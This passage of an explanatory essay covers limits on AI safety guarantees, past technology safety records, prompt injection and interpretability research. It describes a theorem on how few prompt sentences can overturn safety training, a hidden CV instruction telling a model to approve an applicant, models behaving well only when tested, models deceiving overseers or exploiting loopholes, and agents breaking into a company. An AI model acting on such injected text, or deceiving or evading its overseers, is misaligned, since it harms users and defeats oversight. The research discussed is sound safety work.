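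Scholars in China must keep their public statements within political limits, but they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, used some of that freedom in a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, which Pekingnology (2026) published in English. He called loss of control the most concerning risk and said that a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers must be avoided. He said past experience will not solve the new problems, because societies once had decades or even a century to absorb a technology. He also offered a historical reason for China's relative optimism about AI. The technologies of earlier industrial revolutions were already mature when they reached China, so the country missed the painful adjustments that Europe and the United States remember,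 but it is among the first countries to have AI.

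## Mathematical results on what cannot be guaranteed

Computer scientists have proved that some guarantees about AI are impossible. Their proofs cover training, explanation and the checking of programs. A correct proof still holds when models improve, so these results may reveal risks that progress will not remove. How far each result applies to real systems depends on its assumptions.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

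Safety alignment usually makes harmful answers unlikely without making them impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions about the model, an attacker can bring back any behaviour that still has a probability above zero after training.

They describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

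P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that its bad and good parts give to that text, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Training reduces α. A prompt acts as evidence about which part the text comes from. If the bad part gives the prompt a much higher probability than the good part does, the model will probably continue in the bad part's style.

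The theorem needs α to be above zero. It also needs the two parts to remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence of the bad part's writing favours the bad part by at least a fixed average amount, β, on a logarithmic scale. Finally, the bad part must stay bad after every possible prompt. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and they require the bad part's average score to be no higher than some negative number γ. For any small number ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is:

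(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

For example, suppose the bad part has a weight of one in a million and is ten times as likely as the good part to produce each sentence of the attacker's prompt (so β is ln 10, or about 2.3). Each sentence then multiplies the odds in favor of the bad part by ten.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, bad part to good part | Weight of the bad part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
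| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 9 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For ε = 0.01, the formula gives 8.6 sentences, so nine are enough. If better training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only three more sentences. Users who are not trying to provoke the behaviour still see it a thousand times less often.

Other defences also lengthen the attack without ruling it out. If the developer puts instructions ahead of the conversation, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to their length. In a long conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. A developer can also generate many answers and show only the best behaved. In the example above, choosing the best of 1,000 answers means the attacker has to write three more sentences.

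Safety training may help the attacker in one respect. Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, and estimated that β was about five times larger after safety training than before. A larger β means a shorter attack. They treat this result as a hint, because nobody can extract the two parts from a real model and they had to substitute a specially trained model for the bad one. Using that substitute, they estimated that about three sentences would overturn the safety-trained model's behaviour, which was close to the observed result.

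The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the bad part stays bad after every prompt. It no longer applies if training teaches a model to refuse after exactly the prompts that an attacker would use. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, while a useful recipe for poison takes many. Finally, the theorem concerns a model on its own, but a developer can limit the length of prompts or have another program read the conversation and stop it. Experiments are needed to measure how often such safeguards fail.

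Training a model to score higher for good behaviour also makes it drift from its original form. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest score possible for a given amount of drift. In tests on safety and summarising text, generating several answers and keeping the best comes close to this limit, so more sophisticated training towards the same score may gain little. However, the calculation assumes a perfect way of scoring answers, which developers do not have.

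### Explanations of single outputs

A bank that has to explain a refused loan might use *feature attribution*, which gives each input, such as income or age, a share of the responsibility for the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the shares add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for some comparison cases. It is *linear* if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties.

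Suppose a credit-scoring model has only one input, income, and an applicant scores 60 while the comparison applicant scores 20. Under completeness, income's share must be 40, whether another $1,000 a year would raise the applicant's score or lower it. An applicant who wants to know the effect of a small change in income therefore can't learn it from the share, which only describes the difference between the two applicants.

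The general theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours near the applicant, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". Call the chance of recognising the first behaviour the specificity and the chance of recognising the second the sensitivity, each measured on the model where the user does worst. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

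No way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat a coin toss, which achieves 50% on both measures. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by constructing a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen attribution share, adjusting what the model does for people far from the applicant. The proof requires comparison cases outside the applicant's neighbourhood and a family of models flexible enough to include the constructed ones, such as ordinary neural networks.

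In experiments on eight standard datasets, the attribution methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case, even though the models were not constructed to fool the user.

The theorem does not rule out other ways of answering the applicant. Someone can change the input slightly, run the model again and see what happens. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random trials never raise a false alarm, and they detect a change of size ε within a distance δ with probability:

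1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an output change of 1% and an input change of up to 5%, five trials have a 92% chance of detecting an effect. For ten inputs that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% requires roughly 20,000 trials. The number of trials rises exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits a loan form much better than a photograph, which has far more inputs.

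Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Income and rent tend to rise together, so one loan model may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs by importance can then cover every input, accurately reflect each model and stay the same across models. The core of the proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. An applicant can still get a true account of the model that refused the loan, but that account may change when the bank retrains the model.

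### Circuits inside the network

Interpretability researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small group of units that produces some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation it takes to find one. In one version of the task, the researcher is given a network, one input and a number u, and has to find at most u units that by themselves give the same output as the whole network.

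This task is *NP-hard*, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also settle P versus NP, the problem on Olah's graph, by proving that P equals NP, which most experts consider unlikely. A network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Other methods are much faster on many networks, but no known method is fast on all of them. Adolfi and colleagues find that the task is still hard for networks with fewer layers, and that for many such tasks even an approximate answer is hard to compute.

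Removing units one at a time may not find the smallest circuit either. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which each unit is on or off, and the output is on if an odd number of units are on. Suppose one unit copies input B and two units copy input A. The two copies of A cancel out, so the output always equals B. All three units look necessary because removing any one of them means the output no longer always equals B, but removing both copies of A together leaves the output unchanged.

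Easier questions can still be useful. A researcher may be content with a working circuit that contains at least one unit it cannot do without. To find such a circuit, the researcher can line up all the units and switch them off from the left. The behaviour is present with none off and gone with all off, so at some point switching off one more unit removes it. Repeatedly halving the range locates such a point in about 20 checks for a million units.

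The hardness results concern the worst case among multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of the models behind chatbots. Networks trained on real data may be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues start from the worst case because researchers don't yet know which simplifying assumptions real networks satisfy.

Hadad and colleagues join a particular network to a copy of one of its circuits and use a verification program to prove that, for every image within a chosen range, the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount. Circuits that researchers had found by testing sample images could fail after tiny changes to the image. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees against another weakness, which is that researchers may find a different circuit if they use different example images. The proofs by Hadad and colleagues cover standard vision models, which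 are far simpler than the largest chatbots. Experiments have to show whether interpretability can keep up with such chatbots.

### Why no program can check every program

Suppose a checker could read any program and always report correctly whether it would ever delete the user's files. We could then take any program X that cannot delete files and add a final line that deletes them. The new program would delete the files exactly when X finishes, so the checker could determine whether X ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so no such checker can exist.

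In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended this reasoning to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. If "never harms anyone" can be defined precisely, it is such a property, and no procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe in this sense.

Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited time and memory. A chatbot does a fixed amount of calculation to produce each word, so the theorem does not apply to that step, although checking the step can still be NP-hard. An AI agent that works for weeks, stores notes and writes its own software is closer to the kind of program the theorem covers.

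Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe. They can use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and reject every program it cannot approve, including some good ones. They can also build the program so that the proof is easy. Imagine an insulin pump whose final instruction is:

dose = the smaller of (requested dose, 5 units)

The pump never receives a command for more than 5 units at a time, however the program arrived at the request. This remains true if the request comes from an AI model that nobody understands, as long as nothing else can command the pump. The proof does not show that 5 units is safe for the patient or that the pump will carry out the command, so someone has to establish both separately.

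### The case that alignment is unsolvable

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the broadest use of such theorems, in a three-part argument. First, people's values do not give developers one stable target, since people disagree, change their minds and may change them further under the influence of AI. Second, even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Third, even systems that meet their targets can do harm together or through their effects on institutions.

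Theorems support only some of the steps.

| Step in the argument | Main support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human values do not fix one stable target | Philosophy, and theorems about combining preferences | Mostly judgement |
| No general procedure can certify alignment | Results on NP-hardness and undecidability | Theorem about the worst case |
| Monitoring cannot reliably detect harm | Theorems about certain systems, and experiments | Proved for some systems, a judgement about the rest |
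| Training rewards an imperfect substitute for what people want | A theorem about substitute rewards, and experiments | Mixed |
| Rare failures add up to serious harm | Arithmetic, and forecasts about scale and competition | Judgement about rates |
| Well-aligned systems can form a harmful group | Simulations and experiments | Evidence, with varying definitions of "aligned" |

Großmann accepts that the results on certification describe the worst case, and that developers can align systems with narrow objectives under restricted conditions. The title is therefore stronger than the argument. "Not solvable" means that nobody can give a general guarantee for open-ended use. A developer might still be able to make one particular system very safe, because developers choose what to build and do not have to check arbitrary programs.

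The theorems about monitoring leave a similar gap. Großmann cites a theorem that, for some specially constructed models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A filter for an ordinary model might still catch nearly all the harmful prompts that people write.

None of these theorems sets a minimum above zero for how often AI systems cause harm, so the risk could be very small even though a perfect guarantee is impossible. A thief can always try to guess a 128-bit encryption key, for example, but each guess has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right, and banks rely on such keys. Wolf and colleagues' theorem is more worrying than most because it also limits how much effort an attacker needs. If a correct guess becomes a thousand times less likely, the thief needs about a thousand times as many guesses, but if a harmful behaviour becomes a thousand times rarer,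 the attacker has to add only a few sentences to the prompt.

The conclusion that alignment cannot make AI safe enough thus depends mainly on the claim that rare failures add up. That claim is reasonable, but the total harm depends on the three factors in the simple model of yearly harm. Großmann also expects failures to spread when AI systems copy themselves, and competition to favour profitable behaviour over safe behaviour, but proofs about computation cannot establish either forecast.

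Großmann's part about harm without misalignment is the least mathematical and perhaps the most useful. In one example, a model that is not allowed to attack software is asked to write a secure chat program. It notices an unknown flaw in a popular encryption library and works around it. The model has behaved well, but its workaround may show an attentive reader where the flaw is. In another example, a small group of hackers gives up on an unfamiliar target, but then an AI system explains the target's software and helps them adapt their code. Each answer is permissible, but together they make the attack possible.

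Großmann concedes that none of the cited studies on groups of AI systems shows that the individual systems were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies weaken the assumption that a group of safe systems is itself safe, but they do not rule out that better alignment of each system would help.

Großmann wants developers and institutions to keep monitoring harm and to prepare for it now, instead of waiting for a solution that may never come. This advice does not depend on the impossibility theorems, because it would also be sensible if alignment were solvable but took 20 years.

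### Guarantees with numbers

David Dalrymple, who lowered his estimate of extinction risk in January 2026, is also a leading advocate of building AI systems that people can prove safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such a system should have three components besides the AI itself:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
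- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

For the insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin changes blood sugar in different patients, and how uncertain those effects are. The specification might allow at most a one in a million chance per year of a dangerous drop in blood sugar. The guarantee would then cover the patient's blood sugar, whereas the 5-unit limit covers only the commands to the pump. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the designers may reject any system the verifier cannot approve.

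Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. Experts examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Even without attackers, tests support only modest claims. They suggest that a self-driving car that has gone a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of going that far without a failure, and it takes about three million miles without one to be 95% confident. The calculation also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but they may change if other drivers learn to bully cautious cars.

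The programme's main difficulty is the world model. By the paper's definition, it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. Engineers can attempt this for a pump, but it is much harder for a general assistant that advises millions of people, because the model must also describe how those people react. Großmann makes this objection, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations. They also admit that "harm" is hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once.

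An error in the world model can matter far more than the strength of the proof. Suppose a verifier shows that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that could cause a disaster. The total risk may then be as high as about 1%. Lowering the proven bound to one in a billion would barely change that figure, while halving the chance of an omission would roughly halve it.

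## The safety record of earlier technologies

Many machines that used to kill people regularly now do so rarely, and people who expect AI risks to pass often appeal to this record. One of the oldest examples is the steam boiler, which heats water in a closed metal vessel. If the metal gives way, the steam can bring down a factory. Engineers built high-pressure boilers before they properly understood them, and for decades they learned mostly from accidents (*Learning from Ignorance*, Safety in Engineering, 2022). Explosions are now very rare. ACHR News' *Boiler accident reports* counts 127 deaths from boilers and pressure vessels in North America in the ten years from 1992, or fewer than 13 a year on average.

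### American steamboats

The steamboats of the Mississippi and its tributaries offer a good test of how much engineers achieved without compulsion, because Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimate how far people travelled as well as how many died. Multiplying their yearly rates by their yearly mileage gives these totals:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
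|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1834–1838 | 53 | 634 | 23 | 273 |
| 1839–1843 | 39 | 316 | 10 | 81 |
| 1848–1852 | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1856–1860 | 25 | 402 | 1.8 | 29 |

Between the first and last periods, the rate of explosions fell by 95%, but deaths rose from 88 to 402. The simple model of yearly harm accounts for this increase. Travel grew 31-fold, the explosion rate fell to 0.048 of its earlier value, and the average explosion killed 3.1 times as many people, partly because boats had become larger and more crowded. Together these changes multiplied deaths by about 4.6.

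Much of the improvement came before 1852, when Congress passed its first strict boiler law. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. The fires kept burning, the water level dropped, and the heat weakened the exposed metal. In the years before the law, many owners fitted a separate "doctor pump" that kept working at the dock. They did so voluntarily, which is good evidence for the optimists.

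The government had also contributed by funding research. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded in 1830 and killed about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water turned into explosive hydrogen. The report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers read it. Confusion about the causes lasted at least until 1849, when the government published 10,000 copies of a summary. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have saved more lives than regulation did.

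In 1838 Congress passed a weak steamboat law that required inspections but set no standard for them, and boat owners paid the inspectors' fees. Langlois and colleagues find that it had no significant effect. That finding is somewhat doubtful, because they do not publish the calculation and the explosion rate more than halved at about that time. The 1852 law required a yearly test of boilers with water at one and a half times the working pressure, and it allowed inspectors to license engineers and order changes. Langlois and colleagues estimate that without this law the rate would still have fallen, to 3.7 explosions per billion person-miles in 1860. The actual rate was already 2.2 in 1853. If the estimate is right, the law brought the improvement forward by more than seven years, though something else that changed around 1852 may explain part of the difference.

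### British boilers

The safety record of low-pressure steam boilers was a poor guide to the safety of high-pressure ones. Steam engines worked for most of the eighteenth century with few explosions, because their boilers rarely ran above 10 pounds per square inch. Early in the nineteenth century, engineers began to use pressures above 30, which made boilers more economical but much more dangerous. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives three recorded deaths from explosions for the first decade of the century, 209 for the 1840s and 710 for the 1860s. Better records and wider use explain part of the increase, but from about 1840 deaths grew faster than the horse-power of the country's engines.

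Deaths from boiler explosions began to fall around 1870, although the number of boilers kept growing. They dropped from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 30 a year in 1883–1885. Parliament contributed little to the decline. Its first law on factory boilers, in 1882, came after deaths had peaked and provided for inquiries into explosions but not for inspections. Bartrip thinks the causes may include stronger steel, machine riveting, better-trained workers, private inspection and an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries. Better medical care may also have saved people who would once have died of their injuries.

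On this evidence, progress with little compulsion made boilers less deadly, but it may not have made them less likely to explode. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a minister said in 1895 that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871. The comparison is rough because he was guessing at the number of boilers, and by 1895 the law covered more kinds of boiler.

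Insurance had a limited effect on boiler safety. Mill owners and engineers in Manchester founded an inspection society in 1855, partly to keep the government from intervening, and insurance companies soon competed with it. In 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20% of boilers, probably those of the more careful owners. Insurers could refuse to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler but could not shut it down, and some owners kept such boilers running, sometimes with disastrous results.

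Other countries relied more on common rules. Fressoz explains in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that the French government set safety standards for boilers, while the British left them to industrialists. In the United States, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1914. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* quotes a Philadelphia engineer who protested against "propaganda" for state control of boiler design.

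### Cars and airliners

American cars killed 0.182 people per million vehicle-miles in 1923–1927 and 0.026 in 1987, a fall of 86% in about 60 years, according to figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. Engineers could have built the seat belt without legislation, but many drivers did not wear one until the law required it.

Progress in aircraft design produced the pressurised jet airliner, and with it a danger that engineers did not yet understand. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the air in 1954, the British authorities grounded the fleet. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside until metal fatigue split it open. Removing the danger required wreckage to study, authorities with the power to ground the fleet, and a published explanation that let other manufacturers design against the same fault.

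Headlines are a poor guide to safety trends. Langlois and colleagues mention that the American public thought airline safety was getting worse in the 1980s, when it was improving.

### Software under attack

Programmers have greatly reduced some kinds of security flaw, even though criminals look for ways around each repair.

One kind of software flaw is the memory error. In C, which is still widely used, a program can write past the end of the space it has reserved. If it reserves room for a 20-letter name and an attacker types 2,000 letters, the excess may overwrite nearby memory that controls what the program does next, which may let the attacker take over the machine. Programmers spent decades finding such mistakes one by one. Languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of them automatically, however skilled the attacker is. But companies still run a lot of old C code, so the risk shrinks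 only as fast as they replace that code or protect it in other ways.

SQL injection took years to fade, even though the remedy is simple. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, an attacker can type a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database will carry it out. The remedy is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and they are now rare on websites. He says a decade of break-ins and data leaks persuaded people to adopt safer methods.

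David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warns that prompt injection may not follow the same course. In his example, a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and one CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve the applicant. This resembles SQL injection because the model treats data as an instruction. But a database can handle commands and data separately, whereas a language model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next.

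Developers can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions, mark the CV as data or scan it for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks harder, but the model's design still lacks the distinction between instructions and data that they try to impose. Filters for known phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword the sentence. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

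His argument is about how present language models work, so a different design could make it obsolete, much as Rust's design prevents many memory errors. The argument also doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, and developers have already made them succeed less often.

David C recommends that developers assume some attacks will succeed and use ordinary software to limit the damage, as the final line of the insulin pump's program limits the dose. He likes the rule that a model reading a stranger's message should have no more power than the stranger. An email assistant could then summarise the message but not forward the inbox. The rule is sensible but hard to adopt, because companies want assistants that can read a message and act on it. Every extra power increases the harm a successful attack can do. He fears that businesses will put language models into most of their software before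 they learn to contain the problem, as they did with SQL.

### Crash tests, moon rockets and nuclear weapons

In *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?* (2026), the American political writer Richard Hanania compares alarming AI tests to crash tests on cars with their seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes removed. Such tests would destroy many dummies but would not show that cars are inherently unsafe. He adds that new technologies outside medicine nearly always bring risks, which usually appear quickly.

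The crash-test comparison is a fair reminder that a model tested without safeguards is not the product people use. But crash tests are contained in the laboratory, so the comparison fits less well when an AI test causes harm outside it, as one did in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. It also fits less well for open-weight models, because someone planning a crime with one has good reason to remove its safeguards, while drivers rarely have a reason to remove their airbags.

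Steam engines fit Hanania's other point poorly, because explosions became a serious danger only when engineers raised the pressure, about a century after the engines came into use. Asbestos is another exception, because the diseases it causes can take decades to appear. Early accidents reveal many risks, but a technology can also develop new ones as it becomes more powerful.

The online essay that expressed Olah's graph in person-years also compares the work done on AI safety with earlier work on steam engine safety and rocketry. Its author roughly estimates that people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety since 2001. Steam engine safety had received 3,600 person-years by about 1870, when most of the remaining work was already fairly clear. Rocketry reached the same range between 1945 and 1954, before anyone had begun to build a moon rocket. The author thinks AI safety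 looks harder than steam engine safety and probably easier than the Apollo program, guesses that 10–20% of the work is done, and does not expect it to be finished in time at the current pace.

Boiler inspectors account for about two-thirds of the person-years in the steam estimate. If that is even roughly right, most of the labour went into checking boilers one at a time rather than inventing better ones.

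Comparisons with nuclear weapons usually support the opposite view, that AI needs strict international control. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticise these comparisons in a 2025 Chinese journal article, *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the Nuclear Analogy Trap"). They point out that people group AI with nuclear technology because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, but this does not make the two alike. A bomb has few uses and needs scarce materials and large facilities that inspectors can watch, while AI has thousands of uses and spreads through shared code. Regulators know what a nuclear danger is, though they may not know where to find it. Su and Jia argue that nobody can reliably foresee what the dangers of AI will be.

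They also object to treating China and the United States as rivals in a new Cold War, because the two economies depend on each other and many other countries matter. They think the nuclear analogy exaggerates the risks of AI and could encourage the arms race it is meant to prevent. Their evidence supports the claim that nuclear controls would fit AI badly. It gives less support to the claim that people exaggerate the danger, because a danger nobody can foresee could also be larger than people fear.

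Su and Jia add that people often choose an analogy to support a policy they already want. An optimist who chooses boilers may be doing this as much as a pessimist who chooses bombs. A better way to judge an analogy is to check whether the causes that made the older technology safer are also present in AI.

### Conditions that helped risks fade

Five conditions recur in the cases where risks faded most reliably: the failures were visible, people survived them, the causes stayed the same, no opponent adapted to the repairs, and some institution could force change.

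**Visible failures.** Nobody could overlook a burst boiler, but people could misunderstand why it burst. British coroners' juries knew little about boilers and nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death, which often ended the inquiry. Many AI failures are just as obvious, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. But a hijacked assistant may leak a user's emails without the user noticing, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test shows no failure in testing for its developers to investigate.

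**Survivable failures.** The steamboat *Moselle* exploded in 1838 and killed 151 people, and Congress passed its first boiler law that year. AI failures so far have also left people able to respond. MIRI disagrees mainly about whether this will remain true with those who expect people to survive their failures and get many more tries. Unlike a cracked boiler, which endangers the people near it, a flaw in a popular model is present everywhere people use the model.

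Steamboat engines had essentially reached their final form by the end of the 1830s, so thousands of craftsmen could improve them gradually, and lessons from one explosion applied to the next boat. Chatbots have also kept the same basic design for several years, which helps lessons carry over from one model to the next. But their abilities change quickly, and those lessons may not be enough to make a much more capable model safe.

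Most earlier technologies had no opponent who adapted to safety measures. Boilers had a mild form of the problem because workers put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and in 1852 Congress responded by requiring a valve in a locked case. SQL injection faded despite determined attackers because the remedy blocked the attack completely. Prompt injection and jailbreaks have no such remedy yet. If a model ever tried to deceive its overseers, they would face an opponent that might improve with each new version.

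Governments had the power to compel safety changes in some earlier technologies. American inspectors could order repairs to a dangerous steamboat after 1852, and the British authorities could ground the Comet. A government with the necessary legal powers could order a company to switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it could not recall an open-weight model, because anyone may have kept a copy. Legislation can also be too slow. Congress took 14 years to replace its weak boiler law with a strong one, but the basic design of the steamboat engine hardly changed in that time. AI developers release new models every few months, so dozens would come out before a law that took as long was passed.

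## Experiments on opacity: is explanation keeping up with models?

From 2017 to 2021, the American military research agency DARPA ran a programme to make AI systems explain their outputs. For example, an intelligence analyst should be able to understand why a system recommended investigating some activity. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes two areas of work: recognising events in mixed media, and choosing actions for an autonomous system in simulated missions. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and about 12,700 people took part in studies of the explanations.

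Some teams produced heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Others fitted a simple model that roughly imitated the complicated one. A heat map can reveal that a system recognises wolves by the snow behind them. But it can't show what the network computed, or whether a general-purpose model has an aim that its developers did not intend. The programme's managers concluded that different users need different explanations and that it is hard to measure whether an explanation works. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that some popular methods for identifying influential inputs can do no better than guessing. Interpretability researchers have since tried to work out what the network computes.

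### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer of the network passes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. Most units in the network respond to many unrelated concepts, not to one each as researchers once hoped. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have units. A concept often corresponds instead to a *direction*, a particular weighted combination of many activations.

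The simplest tool for finding a direction is a *linear probe*. Researchers label some requests as harmful and others as harmless, and record the activations h₁, h₂ and so on for each request. An algorithm then chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and so on that best separate the two groups by this score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

A probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds every list of activations from a few of them:

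h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ, where nearly all the a's are zero

Here each d is a feature and each a is that feature's strength. People or other AI systems then read the texts that activate a feature and label it. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million is at most 3% of them.

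A list of features does not explain how the model uses them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, replace part of a model with a more readable substitute that imitates it, then draw a graph of how the features influence one another on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might have worked out first that Dallas is in Texas. They tested this in four steps:

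1. They grouped features with related meanings, such as those for Dallas, Texas and "capital".
2. The graph showed the Dallas features activating the Texas features, which combined with the "capital" features to produce "Austin". A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also at work.
3. They suppressed the Dallas features in the real model. The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals.
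4. They replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

The last step is the most convincing, because a wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to predict that answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line. In one example, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the previous line, and changing them changed how the next line ended. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

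The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even these successes reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method studies a substitute that does not match the model exactly, and nobody can interpret the part the substitute gets wrong. It also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so it can't explain why the model draws on those words. Someone studying how the model works can learn a great deal from the successful quarter, but someone checking whether it is safe also needs to know what is happening in the other three quarters.

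### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, recognising harmful requests. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples, using the activations of a small model, Gemma 2 9B. They tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, including types of jailbreak absent from the training data. Some test requests only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

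A linear probe handled unfamiliar requests better than a few clean features did. The team had expected the reverse, because a probe might pick up accidents of the training data. On the unfamiliar requests, the probe would score a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.9% of the time. No single feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

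The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not call the tool useless. An autoencoder feature that responded to question marks had shown them that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison, which made it a little unfair to the autoencoders, because the probe might otherwise have learned to look for question marks.

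Other results support this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) matched the autoencoders' results with simpler methods, including on finding faults in datasets. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The same check can't be run on a real model, because its true features aren't known.

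These results count against the hope that one tool will make a whole model readable. They are still encouraging in a narrower way, because a method that takes very little compute could read harmful intent directly from the activations. But a probe needs labelled examples. Developers have thousands of harmful requests to train on, but no confirmed examples of an advanced model secretly plotting on its own initiative. They have to use staged deception instead, and a probe may learn to recognise the staging. The evidence so far is unsettled. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) reports that lie detectors fail on role-play and rely on accidental patterns, while *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) reports that probes catch sabotage and deception that models do not put into words.

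### Searching for planted objectives

One way to test interpretability tools is to give a model a secret fault and ask other people to find it. Amodei's essay briefly describes an Anthropic experiment of this kind. A "red team" gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" investigated what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result shows that an audit can work, but it is a single case, and the blue teams knew there was something to find.

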